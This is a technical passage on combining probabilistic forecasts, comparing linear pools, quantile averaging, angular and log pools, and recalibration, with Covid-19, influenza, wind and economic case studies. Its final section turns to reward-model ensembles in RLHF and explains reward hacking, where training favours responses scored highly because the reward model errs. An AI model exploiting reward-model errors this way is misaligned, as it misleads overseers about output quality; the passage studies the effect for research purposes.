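Suppose 40 of 41 models have a 90th percentile of 1,000 weekly deaths, while a faulty model has one of 100,000. The average of these percentiles is about 3,400 and the median is 1,000. A linear pool would also limit the error at this level. If the faulty model's whole distribution lies above the others, the pool's 90th percentile rises only to about the other models' 92nd. But the faulty model holds 2.4% of the pool's probability, so the pool's 99th percentile falls in the middle of that model's distribution. The median barely changes at any level, but it would respond just as little to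 a lone model that correctly predicted a surge.

### Covid-19 projections months ahead

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020. In each round, four to nine teams made projections for the next 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. The organizers chose a linear pool because they believed the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic. From the fourth round on, their main ensemble was the trimmed version described earlier, which drops the highest and lowest probability at each value. Trimming leaves seven probabilities at each value when there are nine models but only two when there are four.

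In an early version of *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton and colleagues scored the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. A projection can miss because its scenario never happened, which doesn't show that the model was bad. The researchers therefore dropped all weeks after a variant the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

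The table shows how often the outcome fell inside the 95% interval:

| | Median single model | Trimmed linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospitalizations | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

If errors are normal, a forecaster whose 95% intervals contain 40% of outcomes states a standard deviation about a quarter of the correct size. The pool's 79% coverage corresponds to a standard deviation a little under two thirds of the correct size. Mixing therefore corrected much but not all of the overconfidence.

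The researchers also compared the trimmed pool with its members on the weighted interval score, for each of the 42 combinations of round and outcome (cases, hospitalizations or deaths). The pool ranked first in 19, more often than any single model, and in the top three in 39. Over all rounds, it outperformed the untrimmed linear pool and the median of the members' quantiles.

The trimmed pool scored better than the untrimmed pool even though its intervals were too narrow and trimming had made them narrower. The weighted interval score penalizes width every week, and an extreme model widens the pool even when it is badly wrong, so trimming probably removed more error than useful uncertainty. The median of the quantiles tends to produce intervals about as wide as a typical member's, which is a problem when that member's 95% intervals contain 40% of outcomes.

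The trimmed pool scored 39% to 58% better than a naive model that assumed no change, but 41% to 104% worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble. The second comparison is weak evidence about pooling rules because the four-week forecasts used much more recent data for most of the period.

The median of a linear pool can also miss a wave when the models project it at different times, a known weakness that Howerton and colleagues mention. Suppose three models make narrow projections that peak at 900 hospital admissions in weeks 3, 5 and 7 respectively, and each projects 100 in all other weeks. At most one model peaks in any week, so the pool's median stays near 100. The quantile average does no better, because its median rises to 367 in each of those three weeks, producing a series of small waves that no model projected. The linear pool does show the peak above its 67th percentile.

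The hub's results fit this pattern. The pool's median projected an increase in only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising. Its 95th percentile did so in 46%, but it also produced more false alarms. Only 38% of the increases it projected were real, compared with 45% for the median. Health officials who read only the median of such a pool could easily miss a surge.

### Four pools of influenza forecasts

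Shandross and colleagues compared the rules on forecasts from FluSight, a challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Teams forecast weekly influenza hospitalizations one to four weeks ahead for the US states and some other areas. The data cover two seasons, with 25 models in 2021–22 and 31 in 2022–23. The researchers gave all models equal weight and compared the pools with a naive baseline:

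| | Weighted interval score | Mean error of the median | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile average | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The linear pool in the table has normal tails. A fourth pool, with lognormal tails, had almost exactly the same score.

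The linear pool scored 13% better than the quantile average and 9% better than the median of quantiles. The errors of their medians differed by less than 5%, so most of the advantage came from the intervals. The individual models' intervals were too narrow. Among the ten models that took part in at least 80% of the two seasons, the 95% intervals contained between 45% and 92% of outcomes. The linear pool's 95% interval contained 96%, but its 50% interval was somewhat too wide.

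The quantile average had the worst score of the pools, and its 95% intervals contained the fewest outcomes. Its medians were also the least accurate, and were particularly poor at longer horizons. After the 2022–23 season peaked in California, for example, it predicted that hospitalizations would keep rising, and more steeply than the other pools did.

Three single models scored better than any pool. One of them, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, did so even though its 95% intervals contained only 70% of outcomes. Evidently, a model with accurate medians can get a good weighted interval score despite being quite overconfident. The linear pool beat the other pools even though the score can penalize overconfidence this lightly.

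The ranking depends heavily on the large wave of 2022–23, because the quantile averages did better in calmer periods. The score is in units of hospitalizations, so large states at the height of an epidemic count far more than small states in quiet weeks. The comparison includes thousands of forecasts but covers only two seasons.

### Neural networks trained from different random starts

Epidemic models differ in their assumptions, but the members of a *deep ensemble* differ only by chance, because developers train the same neural network several times on the same data with different random starting weights. Schulz and Lerch made an early systematic comparison of the two pooling rules for such ensembles. They used three types of network, which output a normal distribution, a flexible quantile function built from polynomials, and a histogram, respectively.

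In their simulations, each network learned from 6,000 cases and then forecast 10,000 new ones. The researchers pooled between 2 and 40 networks and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. Because they had created the data, they knew the best possible forecast. They took the gap in CRPS between that forecast and an average single network, and measured a pool's skill as the share of the gap it closed.

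When the noise in the data was normal, the networks with normal outputs were already well calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap, and the linear pool at most 2.5%. The linear pool did better when the noise was skewed, which a normal distribution can't represent. The results for all three types of network were mixed:

| Network's output | Better rule with normal noise | Better rule with skewed noise |
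|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Quantile average | Linear pool |
| Flexible quantile function | Quantile average | About equal |
| Histogram | About equal | Quantile average |

The linear pool probably had the better CRPS under skewed noise because a mixture can take a shape that none of its members has. Quantile averaging keeps the members' normal shape, which is wrong for skewed noise. Better coverage can't be the reason, because the linear pool's intervals contained too many outcomes and their coverage was further from the target than the quantile average's. With the flexible networks under normal noise, the linear pool had more accurate coverage but a worse CRPS.

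Neither rule could repair badly calibrated members. With normally distributed noise, the histogram networks gave intervals more than twice as long as the best possible ones, and both pooled forecasts were still too wide. Schulz and Lerch also tried shifting or rescaling the quantile average to fit a separate set of data. Narrowing it fixed the calibration in this case. For the networks that were already calibrated, the plain quantile average did better than the fitted versions.

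They then turned to real forecasts of wind gusts over Germany, up to 18 hours ahead. They trained 100 networks of each type and drew random subsets to pool. The first type of network now gave a logistic distribution cut off at zero, instead of the normal distribution from the simulations. For these networks and the flexible ones, the linear pool reduced CRPS by up to 1.6% compared with the average single network. Quantile averaging did better for all three types, and fitting a shift and a stretch helped further. The fitted shift also made the medians more biased, perhaps because gusts were somewhat stronger in the data used for fitting than in the test data. (The 1.6% isn't comparable with the 12.5% from the simulation. Nobody knows the best possible forecast of real wind, so the percentage here is a share of the whole score and not of a gap.)

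Most of the gain came from the first ten networks, and little came after twenty. Averaging ten networks would remove 90% of the variance in any part of the error that is independent across networks, and averaging twenty would remove 95%. Schulz and Lerch recommend using at least ten networks and improving each one as much as possible, because pooling generally didn't change which type of network was best.

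They prefer quantile averaging only for ensembles of this kind. They think a linear pool may represent the possible outcomes better if members use different models or input data.

As further evidence that quantile averaging tends to beat the linear pool, they cite Busetti's 2017 study of economic forecasts, the source of the earlier finding about members with large biases. However, quantile averaging helps with biases only if they differ between members. Suppose outcomes scatter around the true centre with a standard deviation of 1. Two members state that standard deviation correctly, but one always places the centre 1.5 too low and the other always places it 1.5 too high. The quantile average is then exactly right, while the linear pool has a variance of 3.25 instead of 1. If both members place the centre 1.5 too high, the two pools are identical, and both are centred 1.5 too high.

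### Several views of one time series

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on a large collection of series that can forecast a new one without further training. Choudhry and colleagues gave such models altered versions, or *views*, of the same history. One view keeps only the latest part of the history, another replaces the values with the changes between them, and a third removes the seasonal pattern. The method then converts each forecast back to the original units. The forecasts in this pool therefore come from the same network and the same series, and differ only in the view used.

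The method has 51 views besides the unaltered history. It tests each one on earlier stretches of the data, where the outcomes are known, and keeps up to three that forecast better than the unaltered history. It then pools their forecasts with the original forecast, giving each equal weight. The researchers ran both pooling rules on the same selected views, so only the rule differed.

They tested four models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. The table shows how far each rule reduced CRPS compared with the original forecast, and on how many tasks the median forecast became better or worse:

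| Model | CRPS reduction, quantile average | CRPS reduction, linear pool | Better/worse, quantile average | Better/worse, linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.04% | 1.07% | 65/27 | 55/38 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.39% | 0.32% | 57/33 | 54/38 |
| PatchTST-FM-R1 | 0.05% | 0.19% | 62/30 | 64/28 |
| Toto-2-313M | 0.58% | 0.66% | 60/31 | 60/32 |

The linear pool had the better CRPS for three of the four models, but never by more than 0.14 percentage points. For Chronos-2, the linear pool was slightly better on average, but the quantile average improved results on ten more tasks.

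The choice of members mattered far more than the pooling rule. When the researchers picked two views at random for Chronos-2 and averaged their quantiles with the original forecast, CRPS became 10.7% worse. When they used the two views that did best in the past tests, CRPS improved by 0.8%.

The quantile average won clearly for most of the deep ensembles, but the linear pool was competitive here, even though all the members come from one network. This may be because the views don't differ by chance alone. In a test on 15 tasks, forecasting from changes instead of values made every model's intervals several times wider. When one member is much wider than the rest, the linear pool keeps the sharp centre that most members agree on. For example, if three members have a standard deviation of 1, a fourth has 5, and all have the same mean, the central 50% interval is 1.8 wide for the linear pool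 and 2.7 for the quantile average.

The researchers also tried a rule that mixes the distributions when the selected views disagree strongly and averages quantiles otherwise. For Chronos-2 on BOOM, a benchmark of 6,750 tasks with data from computer monitoring, the rule did at least as well as the original forecast on 85% of tasks, compared with 69% for the linear pool alone. On GIFT-Eval, its CRPS gain was about a third smaller than the linear pool's. The rule also used a different loss to select the views, so switching may not fully account for either result.

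### What remains after reading back nine quantiles

The foundation models output only nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. To compute a linear pool, Choudhry and colleagues join each member's quantiles with straight lines and extend the outermost lines until they reach probabilities of 0 and 1. They average the resulting CDFs and read nine quantiles off the average.

Nine quantiles preserve much of the linear pool's shape. In the running example, they are about −0.84, −0.25, 0.25, 0.84, 2, 3.16, 3.75, 4.25 and 4.84. They lie 0.5 to 0.6 apart around each member's mean but almost 1.2 apart on either side of 2, so the dip between the peaks is still visible. The tails are lost, however. If B reports only nine quantiles, the line through its top two reaches a probability of 1 at 5.72, so the pool gives no chance to higher values, whereas the true pool gives them a 2.1% chance.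 The benchmark scores use the same nine levels, so they can't show which rule is better in the outer tenth on either side.

The linear pool's guarantee on CRPS applies to the averaged CDF before the reading back, as explained earlier. The quantile average has a further guarantee in this method, which concerns the past data used to select the views. Let ε be the smallest improvement that any selected view made over the original forecast in those tests, and let w₀ be the weight of the original forecast. The pool's loss in the same tests, as a share of the original forecast's loss, is then at most

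1 − (1 − w₀) × ε

With three selected views, w₀ is one quarter, so if the weakest view improved on the original by 2%, the pool must have improved by at least 1.5%. This guarantee follows from the convexity of the loss at each quantile. It fails for the linear pool because that pool's quantiles aren't weighted averages of the members' quantiles. The guarantee doesn't cover future data, and the linear pool did about as well without it on the benchmark tasks.

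### What separates the cases

The members' overconfidence explains the linear pool's uneven record better than the forecast horizon does. The Covid-19 hubs pooled quantiles for the next four weeks and mixed distributions for the next several months, but the linear pool won for influenza, where forecasts also extended no more than four weeks ahead. The 95% intervals of most epidemic models contained far too few outcomes, for influenza as well as for the Covid-19 scenarios, and the extra width of the linear pool made up for this. The simulated networks with normal outputs were close to calibrated, so the extra width was mostly harmful.

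The difference in calibration may arise because the simulated networks learned from thousands of cases that resembled the test cases, whereas the epidemic models had to forecast new variants and a season with unusual timing. Networks trained from different random starts may become just as overconfident when conditions change, and the linear pool might then be the better choice for them too. The wind-gust data don't test this, because the training and test cases were broadly similar.

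Calibration doesn't explain every result. The linear pool also did better when the members shared a wrong shape, and it did about as well when some members were probably much wider than others. In both cases, averaging quantiles preserves or spreads a fault that mixing can reduce. Quantile averaging does better when members have the right shape and width but their centres are off in different directions, as in the example with two biased members.

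When a pool has many members of uneven quality, its treatment of extreme forecasts also matters. Both Covid-19 hubs kept their basic approach but reduced the influence of outliers, one by taking medians and the other by trimming. In the influenza data, using the median of the quantiles instead of their average improved the score by about 5%, and switching from that median to the linear pool improved it by another 9%.

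## Adjusting the pool and testing it

Past outcomes may show that neither plain average fits. For symmetric members of equal width, Taylor and Meng suggest comparing each pool's variance with past errors. The quantile average is the better choice if both pools are too wide, and the linear pool is better if both are too narrow. If the quantile average is too narrow and the linear pool too wide, a rule between them should fit better than either.

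### Trimming and medians

*Exterior trimming* drops the members with the lowest and highest means and averages the rest, which narrows a linear pool. *Interior trimming* drops members from the middle, which widens it. Suppose five normal members have standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9:

| Rule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3 | 11 |
| Linear pool without the members at 0 and 9 | 2 | 1.7 |
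| Linear pool without the member at 2 | 3.25 | 13.2 |
| Quantile average | 3 | 1 |
| Median pool | 2 | 1 |

Trimming can change the mean, unlike switching between the two plain averages. It also discards the member at 9, which is a mistake if only that member noticed a real danger.

One can also trim separately at each value by dropping the highest and lowest probabilities there, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did. In this example the result is the same, because the members' CDFs never cross. But this method also removes members that are unusually narrow or wide. If three members are normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1, 3 and 9, the one with standard deviation 3 has the middle probability at every value, so only that member remains.

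The *median pool* trims all but the middle probability at each value. With an odd number of members, taking the median of their quantiles at each level gives the same distribution. With five members, for example, the median of their CDFs at x is at least u exactly when three or more members have a probability of at least u there. Those are the members whose u-quantiles are x or less, so this happens exactly when the median u-quantile is x or less, which makes the two distributions the same.

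With an even number of members, the median is the average of the two middle values, so it again matters whether we average probabilities or quantiles. For A and B in the running example, the median of the CDFs is the linear pool, and the median of the quantiles is the quantile average. With many members the difference is usually small, because it depends only on the middle two values at each point.

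A median pool of calibrated members is still too wide, but less so than a linear pool, according to a 2013 result by Hora and colleagues that Taylor and Meng cite.

### Averaging at an angle

The linear pool averages the members' curves vertically and the quantile average does so horizontally. *Angular averaging*, which Taylor and Meng proposed, works along sloping lines:

1. Rescale the horizontal axis to length 1, so that it covers at least the 1st to the 99th percentile of every member.
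2. Draw many parallel lines that fall from left to right at an angle θ to the horizontal. Each line crosses each member's CDF once.
3. Average the crossing points on each line. The averages trace out the pooled CDF.

An angle of 0° gives the quantile average, and 90° gives the linear pool. A shortcut that needs no drawing uses k = L / tan θ, where θ is the angle and L is the length of the axis before rescaling. It adds k × u to each member's u-quantile, computes the linear pool of the shifted distributions, and subtracts k × u from the pool's u-quantile.

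In the running example, L is about 8.65. An angle of 45° gives a variance of about 2.5 and about a 10% chance of a value above 4. Both figures fall between those for the two plain averages. The pool keeps a single peak until the angle is close to 80°, so a search for the best angle should include values close to 90°.

The mean of an angular average always equals the average of the members' means, and its variance is below the linear pool's. For symmetric, single-peaked members that differ only by a shift, the variance rises steadily with the angle. The angular average's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is never worse than the average of the members' scores.

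Taylor and Meng tested angular averaging on electricity prices for each of the 24 hours of the day, over a four-year test period. They chose the angle using the previous year's data. When they pooled three forecasting methods, angular averaging had a CRPS 0.6% lower than the linear pool and 1.9% lower than the quantile average. It was significantly better than the linear pool for 16 of the 24 hours and significantly better than the quantile average for 22. It was not significantly worse than either for any hour.

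They also returned to the survey of American economists, with data up to 2023, and added a similar survey by the European Central Bank. Positive figures in the table mean a lower CRPS than the linear pool's:

| Series | Quantile average | Angular average |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | −0.2% | 0.6% |
| US inflation | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| European growth | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| European inflation | −1.6% | 0.0% |
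| European unemployment | −2.9% | −0.9% |

These results weaken the case for quantile averaging from the older analysis of the American survey. The quantile average was better than the linear pool for only one of the five series. Angular averaging mostly avoided the quantile average's losses, because the fitted angle for European growth and inflation was almost always 90°.

The best direction can differ between the centre and the tails. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, therefore replace the parallel lines with rays from a few fixed points, so that the angle changes gradually along the curve. Rays that are horizontal in both tails and vertical in the centre can produce a pool narrower than the quantile average, while the opposite arrangement can produce one wider than the linear pool. This method needs more past data because it has to estimate the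 positions of the fixed points.

### The log pool and generalized means

The log pool multiplies the members' densities instead of adding them:

f_log(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. For normal members, the result is normal, with

1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² × Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²

The log pool therefore gives more weight to confident members. If B's standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 while A stays the same, the log pool's mean falls from 2 to 0.4, whereas both plain averages keep a mean of 2. This helps if the members' confidence reflects how much they know, but is dangerous if one of them is overconfident.

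Any member can also veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, since one zero makes the whole product zero. In the earlier grading example, one AI judge was choosing between 2 and 3 and the other between 4 and 5, so the product is zero for every grade and the log pool is undefined.

The log pool gives the same result whether the members update on new shared evidence before pooling or the pool is updated afterwards. By Bayes' rule, every member multiplies its density by the same likelihood and rescales. Because the weights sum to one, the log pool changes by that same factor, up to rescaling. Neither plain average generally has this property.

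Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, place the log pool and the linear pool in one family. Its members are generalized means of densities. For k equally weighted members and an order r, the pooled density is

f_r(x) = [(f₁(x)^r + … + f_k(x)^r) / k]^(1/r) / Z

Order 1 gives the linear pool, and the log pool is the limit as the order r approaches 0. The pool approaches the highest density at each value when r is very large, and the lowest when r is very negative. Order −1 takes a harmonic mean of the densities at matching values, whereas the quantile average takes one at matching quantiles.

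At order ½, the pool in the running example is a mixture with 44% of its weight on A, 44% on B and 12% on a normal distribution centred at 2. Its variance is 4.5.

For orders from 0 to 1, the pool's logarithmic loss never exceeds the members' average loss, whatever the outcome. A generalized mean rises with its order, so at orders of 0 or more, the mean before rescaling is at least the geometric mean, whose logarithmic loss equals the members' average. At orders of 1 or less, this mean is at most the ordinary average, so Z is at most 1, and dividing by Z never lowers the density.

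The guarantee fails outside that range, as the extremes of the running example show. If the outcome is 2, where A and B have equal densities, the highest-density rule has a loss of 3.59, while each member has a loss of 2.92. If the outcome is 4, the lowest-density rule has a loss of 5.83, while the members average 4.92.

Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the family on ensembles of ten neural networks that classify images or film reviews. The best order was about 0.3 to 0.5 for skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews and 1.4 for everyday objects. Neither the log pool nor the linear pool was consistently better. Pools with orders between 0 and 1 beat the individual networks on all three tasks, and pools with very negative orders did badly.

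### Recalibrating the pool

The rules so far change how the members combine. Recalibration instead corrects the pool's width or position by using past outcomes.

The *spread-adjusted linear pool* stretches or shrinks each member around its own median mᵢ before mixing:

G(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(mᵢ + (x − mᵢ)/c)

A value of c below 1 narrows the members but doesn't change the distances between them, so in the running example no value of c can bring the variance below 4. This correction suits members that mostly agree.

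The *beta-transformed linear pool* works on the pooled probabilities:

G(x) = B(F_pool(x))

Here B is the CDF of a beta distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β. If both are 1, the pooled distribution stays the same. Equal values above 1 move probability from the tails towards the centre, equal values below 1 do the reverse, and unequal values shift the distribution sideways. With α = β = 2, for example, B(p) = 3p² − 2p³, so a pooled cumulative probability of 0.25 becomes about 0.16.

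Gneiting and Ranjan fitted both corrections by minimizing the logarithmic loss on past cases. To forecast the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, they pooled eight normal distributions built from weather models, fitting on 500 days and testing on 559. The plain linear pool had a loss of 2.010, the spread-adjusted pool 1.961 and the beta-transformed pool 1.960. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the corrections reduced the loss by only 0.001, because the plain pool was already close to calibrated.

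A quantile average can have a fitted shift a and stretch s:

Q(u) = a + s × Q_avg(u)

Schulz and Lerch choose a and s by minimizing CRPS on data that the members didn't train on. The stretch s multiplies every value, so it moves the centre as well as changing the width. In the running example, s = 1.5 raises the standard deviation to 1.5 but also moves the mean from 2 to 3, and a = −1 moves the mean back to 2.

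The table applies these corrections to the running example, with parameters chosen only for illustration:

| Rule | Variance | Central 80% interval | Chance above 4 | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 1 | 0.72 to 3.28 | 2% | 1 |
| Quantile average, s = 1.5, a = −1 | 2.25 | 0.08 to 3.92 | 9% | 1 |
| Angular average, 45° | 2.5 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 10% | 1 |
| Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 2 | 3.2 | −0.27 to 4.27 | 16% | 2 |
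| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 0.8 | 4.64 | −0.67 to 4.67 | 25% | 2 |
| Linear pool | 5 | −0.84 to 4.84 | 25% | 2 |

If members are miscalibrated to very different degrees, it may be better to correct each one before pooling. Gneiting and Ranjan see potential benefits in this approach and used it for the weather models, whose raw forecasts were single numbers.

### Recalibration that changes over time

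If the pool is sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow, a correction fitted once is right only on average. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) let the correction change over time. Like the beta transformation, their method replaces the pooled CDF F(x) with τ(F(x)), where τ increases from 0 to 1. For instance, if 20% of outcomes fall below the pool's 10% quantile, τ(0.1) should be 0.2.

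After each outcome, the method adjusts τ in the direction that would have most reduced the latest forecast's logarithmic loss. It runs five versions with different speeds of adjustment, including one that never changes τ, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. An extended version adds a small neural network, which takes the width, skewness and tail lengths of the current pool as inputs and adjusts τ before the outcome is known. The researchers tried the beta CDF and a spline for τ. A spline is a more flexible curve made of joined pieces, and it can also correct errors with several peaks.

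In simulations, changing τ over time without the network gave a higher logarithmic loss than a fixed correction in six of seven scenarios. In the seventh, where the members switched between close agreement and wide disagreement, its loss was lower by 0.07 to 0.09 per forecast. Adding the network increased that advantage to between 0.09 and 0.12, because the network detected changes in the pool's shape immediately.

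The results on real data were modest. For the exchange rates of nine currencies against the dollar, the linear pool was already close to calibrated, and no correction significantly improved its logarithmic loss. For US inflation, the pool's forecasts were too high, and every correction fixed most of the miscalibration. The fixed spline increased the logarithmic loss by 0.045 and the fixed beta correction reduced it by 0.032, but neither change was statistically significant.

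Wu and Griffin also derive a limit on what recalibration can achieve. Suppose that 60% of outcomes, instead of 50%, fall in the pool's central 50% interval, and that nothing else is wrong. The best possible correction then improves the expected logarithmic loss by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02

Estimating the correction introduces error, which reduces the gain from it. A standard large-sample approximation puts the expected loss at d/(2n) for d parameters and n cases. Fitting two parameters to 50 cases gives an expected loss of about 0.02, which would cancel the gain. The spline for inflation had 13 parameters and at most 150 quarters of data, so its expected loss was at least about 0.04, close to the actual loss.

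### The adjustments compared

The most useful comparison covers weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Taylor and Meng pooled forecasts for one to four weeks ahead and tested the pools over 74 weeks. They scored them by the average pinball loss at 23 quantiles. Each figure shows the improvement over an equally weighted linear pool, averaged over the 52 series:

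| Rule | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Linear pool with exterior trimming | 2.8% |
| Angular average, weights from past scores | 2.7% |
| Linear pool, weights from past scores | 2.0% |
| Median pool | 1.9% |
| Angular average, angle fixed at 67.5° | 1.4% |
| Angular average, fitted angle | 0.8% |
| Linear pool with interior trimming | −0.9% |
| Beta-transformed pool, weights from past scores | −1.4% |
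| Quantile average | −5.0% |

Simple rules did well. The median pool, which has no parameters to fit, beat the equally weighted angular average with a fitted angle. Fixing the angle at 67.5° also beat fitting it, although nobody could have known beforehand that 67.5° would do better than 45°, which gained only 0.2%. The researchers fitted the angle separately for each series, starting with only ten weeks of data.

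The beta-transformed pool was the best rule for the national series, with an improvement of 14.6%, but it did worse than the plain linear pool for most groups of states. Its two fitted parameters can correct a large, steady error but may also adapt to noise in a short series.

### When to fit weights

Weights are worth fitting when members clearly differ in quality and have a long shared record. In the electricity data, the worst of the three methods had a CRPS nearly 50% higher than the best. Weights based on the previous year's scores improved the linear pool by 3.9%, far more than choosing a better angle did.

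Weights fitted to little data are mostly noise. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation with three members, the fitted weights of the linear pool were 0.21, 0.25 and 0.53, each with a standard error of about 0.08, using 500 cases. With 50 cases, the standard errors would be about 0.25, as large as two of the weights.

A safer approach is to make each member's weight inversely proportional to its average past loss, as Taylor and Meng did for Covid-19 deaths. A member with twice another's loss gets half the weight, so no member drops out because of a few bad weeks. For electricity, they first raised the losses to a fitted power, which lets the weights differ more. For the economists' surveys, they used equal weights because individual forecasters' records were too short.

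Fitted weights don't rank the members either. For the Seattle temperatures, one American weather model received 39% of the linear pool's weight and another from the same agency received none. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that the two models' forecasts were highly correlated, so the second added little to the first. If the first were removed, the second should probably get some weight.

Choosing members can work as well as weighting them. Wu and Griffin cite a 2023 study by Diebold and colleagues in which a simple average of a small, well-chosen group did at least as well as more complex schemes. With fewer than about a hundred independent cases, equal weights are the sensible default, perhaps after removing clearly broken members. Fitting a separate weight for each of ten members takes several hundred cases.

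### Testing on held-out cases

A fair test needs cases that were not used to choose the rule, the weights or the corrections. For forecasts, the test cases should come later than the fitting cases, because a random split lets the fit use information from the future.

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the 50% and 90% intervals. It helps to count misses above and below separately, because if nearly all are on one side, the pool is biased, and widening it would not correct the bias.

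A calibration histogram uses the whole distribution. For each case, compute the pooled CDF at the outcome, which gives the outcome's position between 0 and 1, and plot how often each range of positions occurs:

| Shape of the histogram | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Flat | None visible |
| U-shaped | Pool too narrow |
| Hump in the middle | Pool too wide |
| Sloping to one side | Pool biased |
| Several peaks | Pool has the wrong shape |

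With 100 cases and ten bars, a calibrated pool has about 10 cases per bar, but a count from 4 to 16 is unremarkable. Five bars are easier to read. For whole-number scores, the CDF jumps at the outcome, so the outcome's position should be a random number within the jump. Otherwise, even a calibrated pool has an uneven histogram. For example, if the pool gives 20% to scores below 3 and 30% to a score of exactly 3, an outcome of 3 gets a random position between 0.2 and 0.5.

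A very vague pool can have a flat histogram, so the test should go beyond calibration and include CRPS and the logarithmic loss, which penalizes narrow pools more heavily. Two pools can be compared by taking the difference between their scores on each case, then calculating the mean and standard error of those differences. If the differences average 0.05 and have a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 250 independent cases for the mean to be twice its standard error.

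If the decision depends on a tail, the test needs a score for that tail. Scoring only the cases where something extreme happened is a mistake, because it rewards forecasters who always predict extremes. Wu and Griffin use the *censored likelihood score*, which avoids this. Written as a loss, it is

−ln f(y) if the outcome y is in the tail, and −ln(1 − P) if it isn't

where f is the pool's density and P is the probability that it gives to the tail. For values above 4 in the running example:

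| Outcome | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 5.42 |

The linear pool's loss is slightly higher than the quantile average's for ordinary outcomes but much lower for outcomes in the tail. If every outcome in the tail were 5, the linear pool would have the lower average loss whenever such outcomes made up more than about 7% of cases.

### How many cases a coverage test needs

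Suppose a pool's 90% intervals really cover only 80% of outcomes. A calibrated pool would miss 10% of the time, and this one misses 20%. The table shows how many misses justify rejecting the pool if the chance of wrongly rejecting a good one is to stay below 5%:

| Cases | Expected misses, good pool | Expected misses, faulty pool | Reject at | Chance of catching the faulty pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
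| 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 or more | 37% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 or more | 56% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 16 or more | 87% |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 28 or more | 99% |

With 20 cases, the test misses the fault more often than it finds it. The test needs about 80 to 90 cases to find the fault four times out of five.

Those cases must be independent, but if a forecast misses for one state during an epidemic, forecasts for other states probably miss in the same week. If misses within a group of m cases have correlation r, the effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 50 states, 20 weeks and a correlation of 0.3 between states in the same week, 1,000 forecasts are equivalent to about 64 independent ones.

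Testing extreme quantiles takes far more data. If outcomes exceed a pool's 99% quantile 2% of the time instead of 1%, a test needs roughly 800 independent cases to have the same four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

### Signs of the wrong rule

A U-shaped histogram shows that a quantile average is too narrow, but not whether stretching it would help. If either A or B is right each time, outcomes cluster around 0 and 4, with few near the pool's peak at 2, and only about 3% fall in the middle fifth of the histogram. If the outcomes instead follow a single normal distribution with the same variance, 9% do. Both histograms are U-shaped because both figures are well below the 20% expected from a calibrated pool. Stretching would fix the second case, but the first needs a linear pool.

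It is easier to tell them apart by measuring where each outcome falls between the members. With two members or two groups of members, compute

(outcome − lower mean) / (higher mean − lower mean)

for the cases in which they clearly disagree. Values that cluster around 0 and 1 mean that one side is usually right, which favours the linear pool. Values around 0.5 mean that the errors cancel, which favours the quantile average.

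The other warning sign is that the pool's intervals stay narrow when its members disagree. Widening every forecast by the same fitted factor does not fix this in a quantile average, and overall coverage can hide it. Suppose a quantile average always has a standard deviation of 1, but its errors have standard deviations of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 when disagreement is low, medium and high. Its 90% intervals then cover 98%, 93% and 79% of outcomes. If each level of disagreement occurs equally often, overall coverage is 90%, so the pool looks calibrated.

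You can detect this by sorting the test cases by between-member spread, dividing them into thirds and checking coverage in each. If coverage falls as disagreement rises, the pool should widen with disagreement, as a linear pool or an angular average does. If a linear pool covers nearly everything in the third with the most disagreement and about the right share elsewhere, it is widening in response to disagreement that is only noise. Each third needs 80 to 90 independent cases, so the check needs about 250 in total.

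## Pooling reward heads for training

A reward estimate changes the responses that the reward heads will have to score next, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore favours responses that score highly because they are good, but also those that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call the second effect *reward hacking*.

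Reward errors that average zero can still make the top-scoring response seem better than it is. Suppose a model writes 32 equally good responses, and each reward estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimated reward of the top-scoring response is then about 2.1 too high on average.

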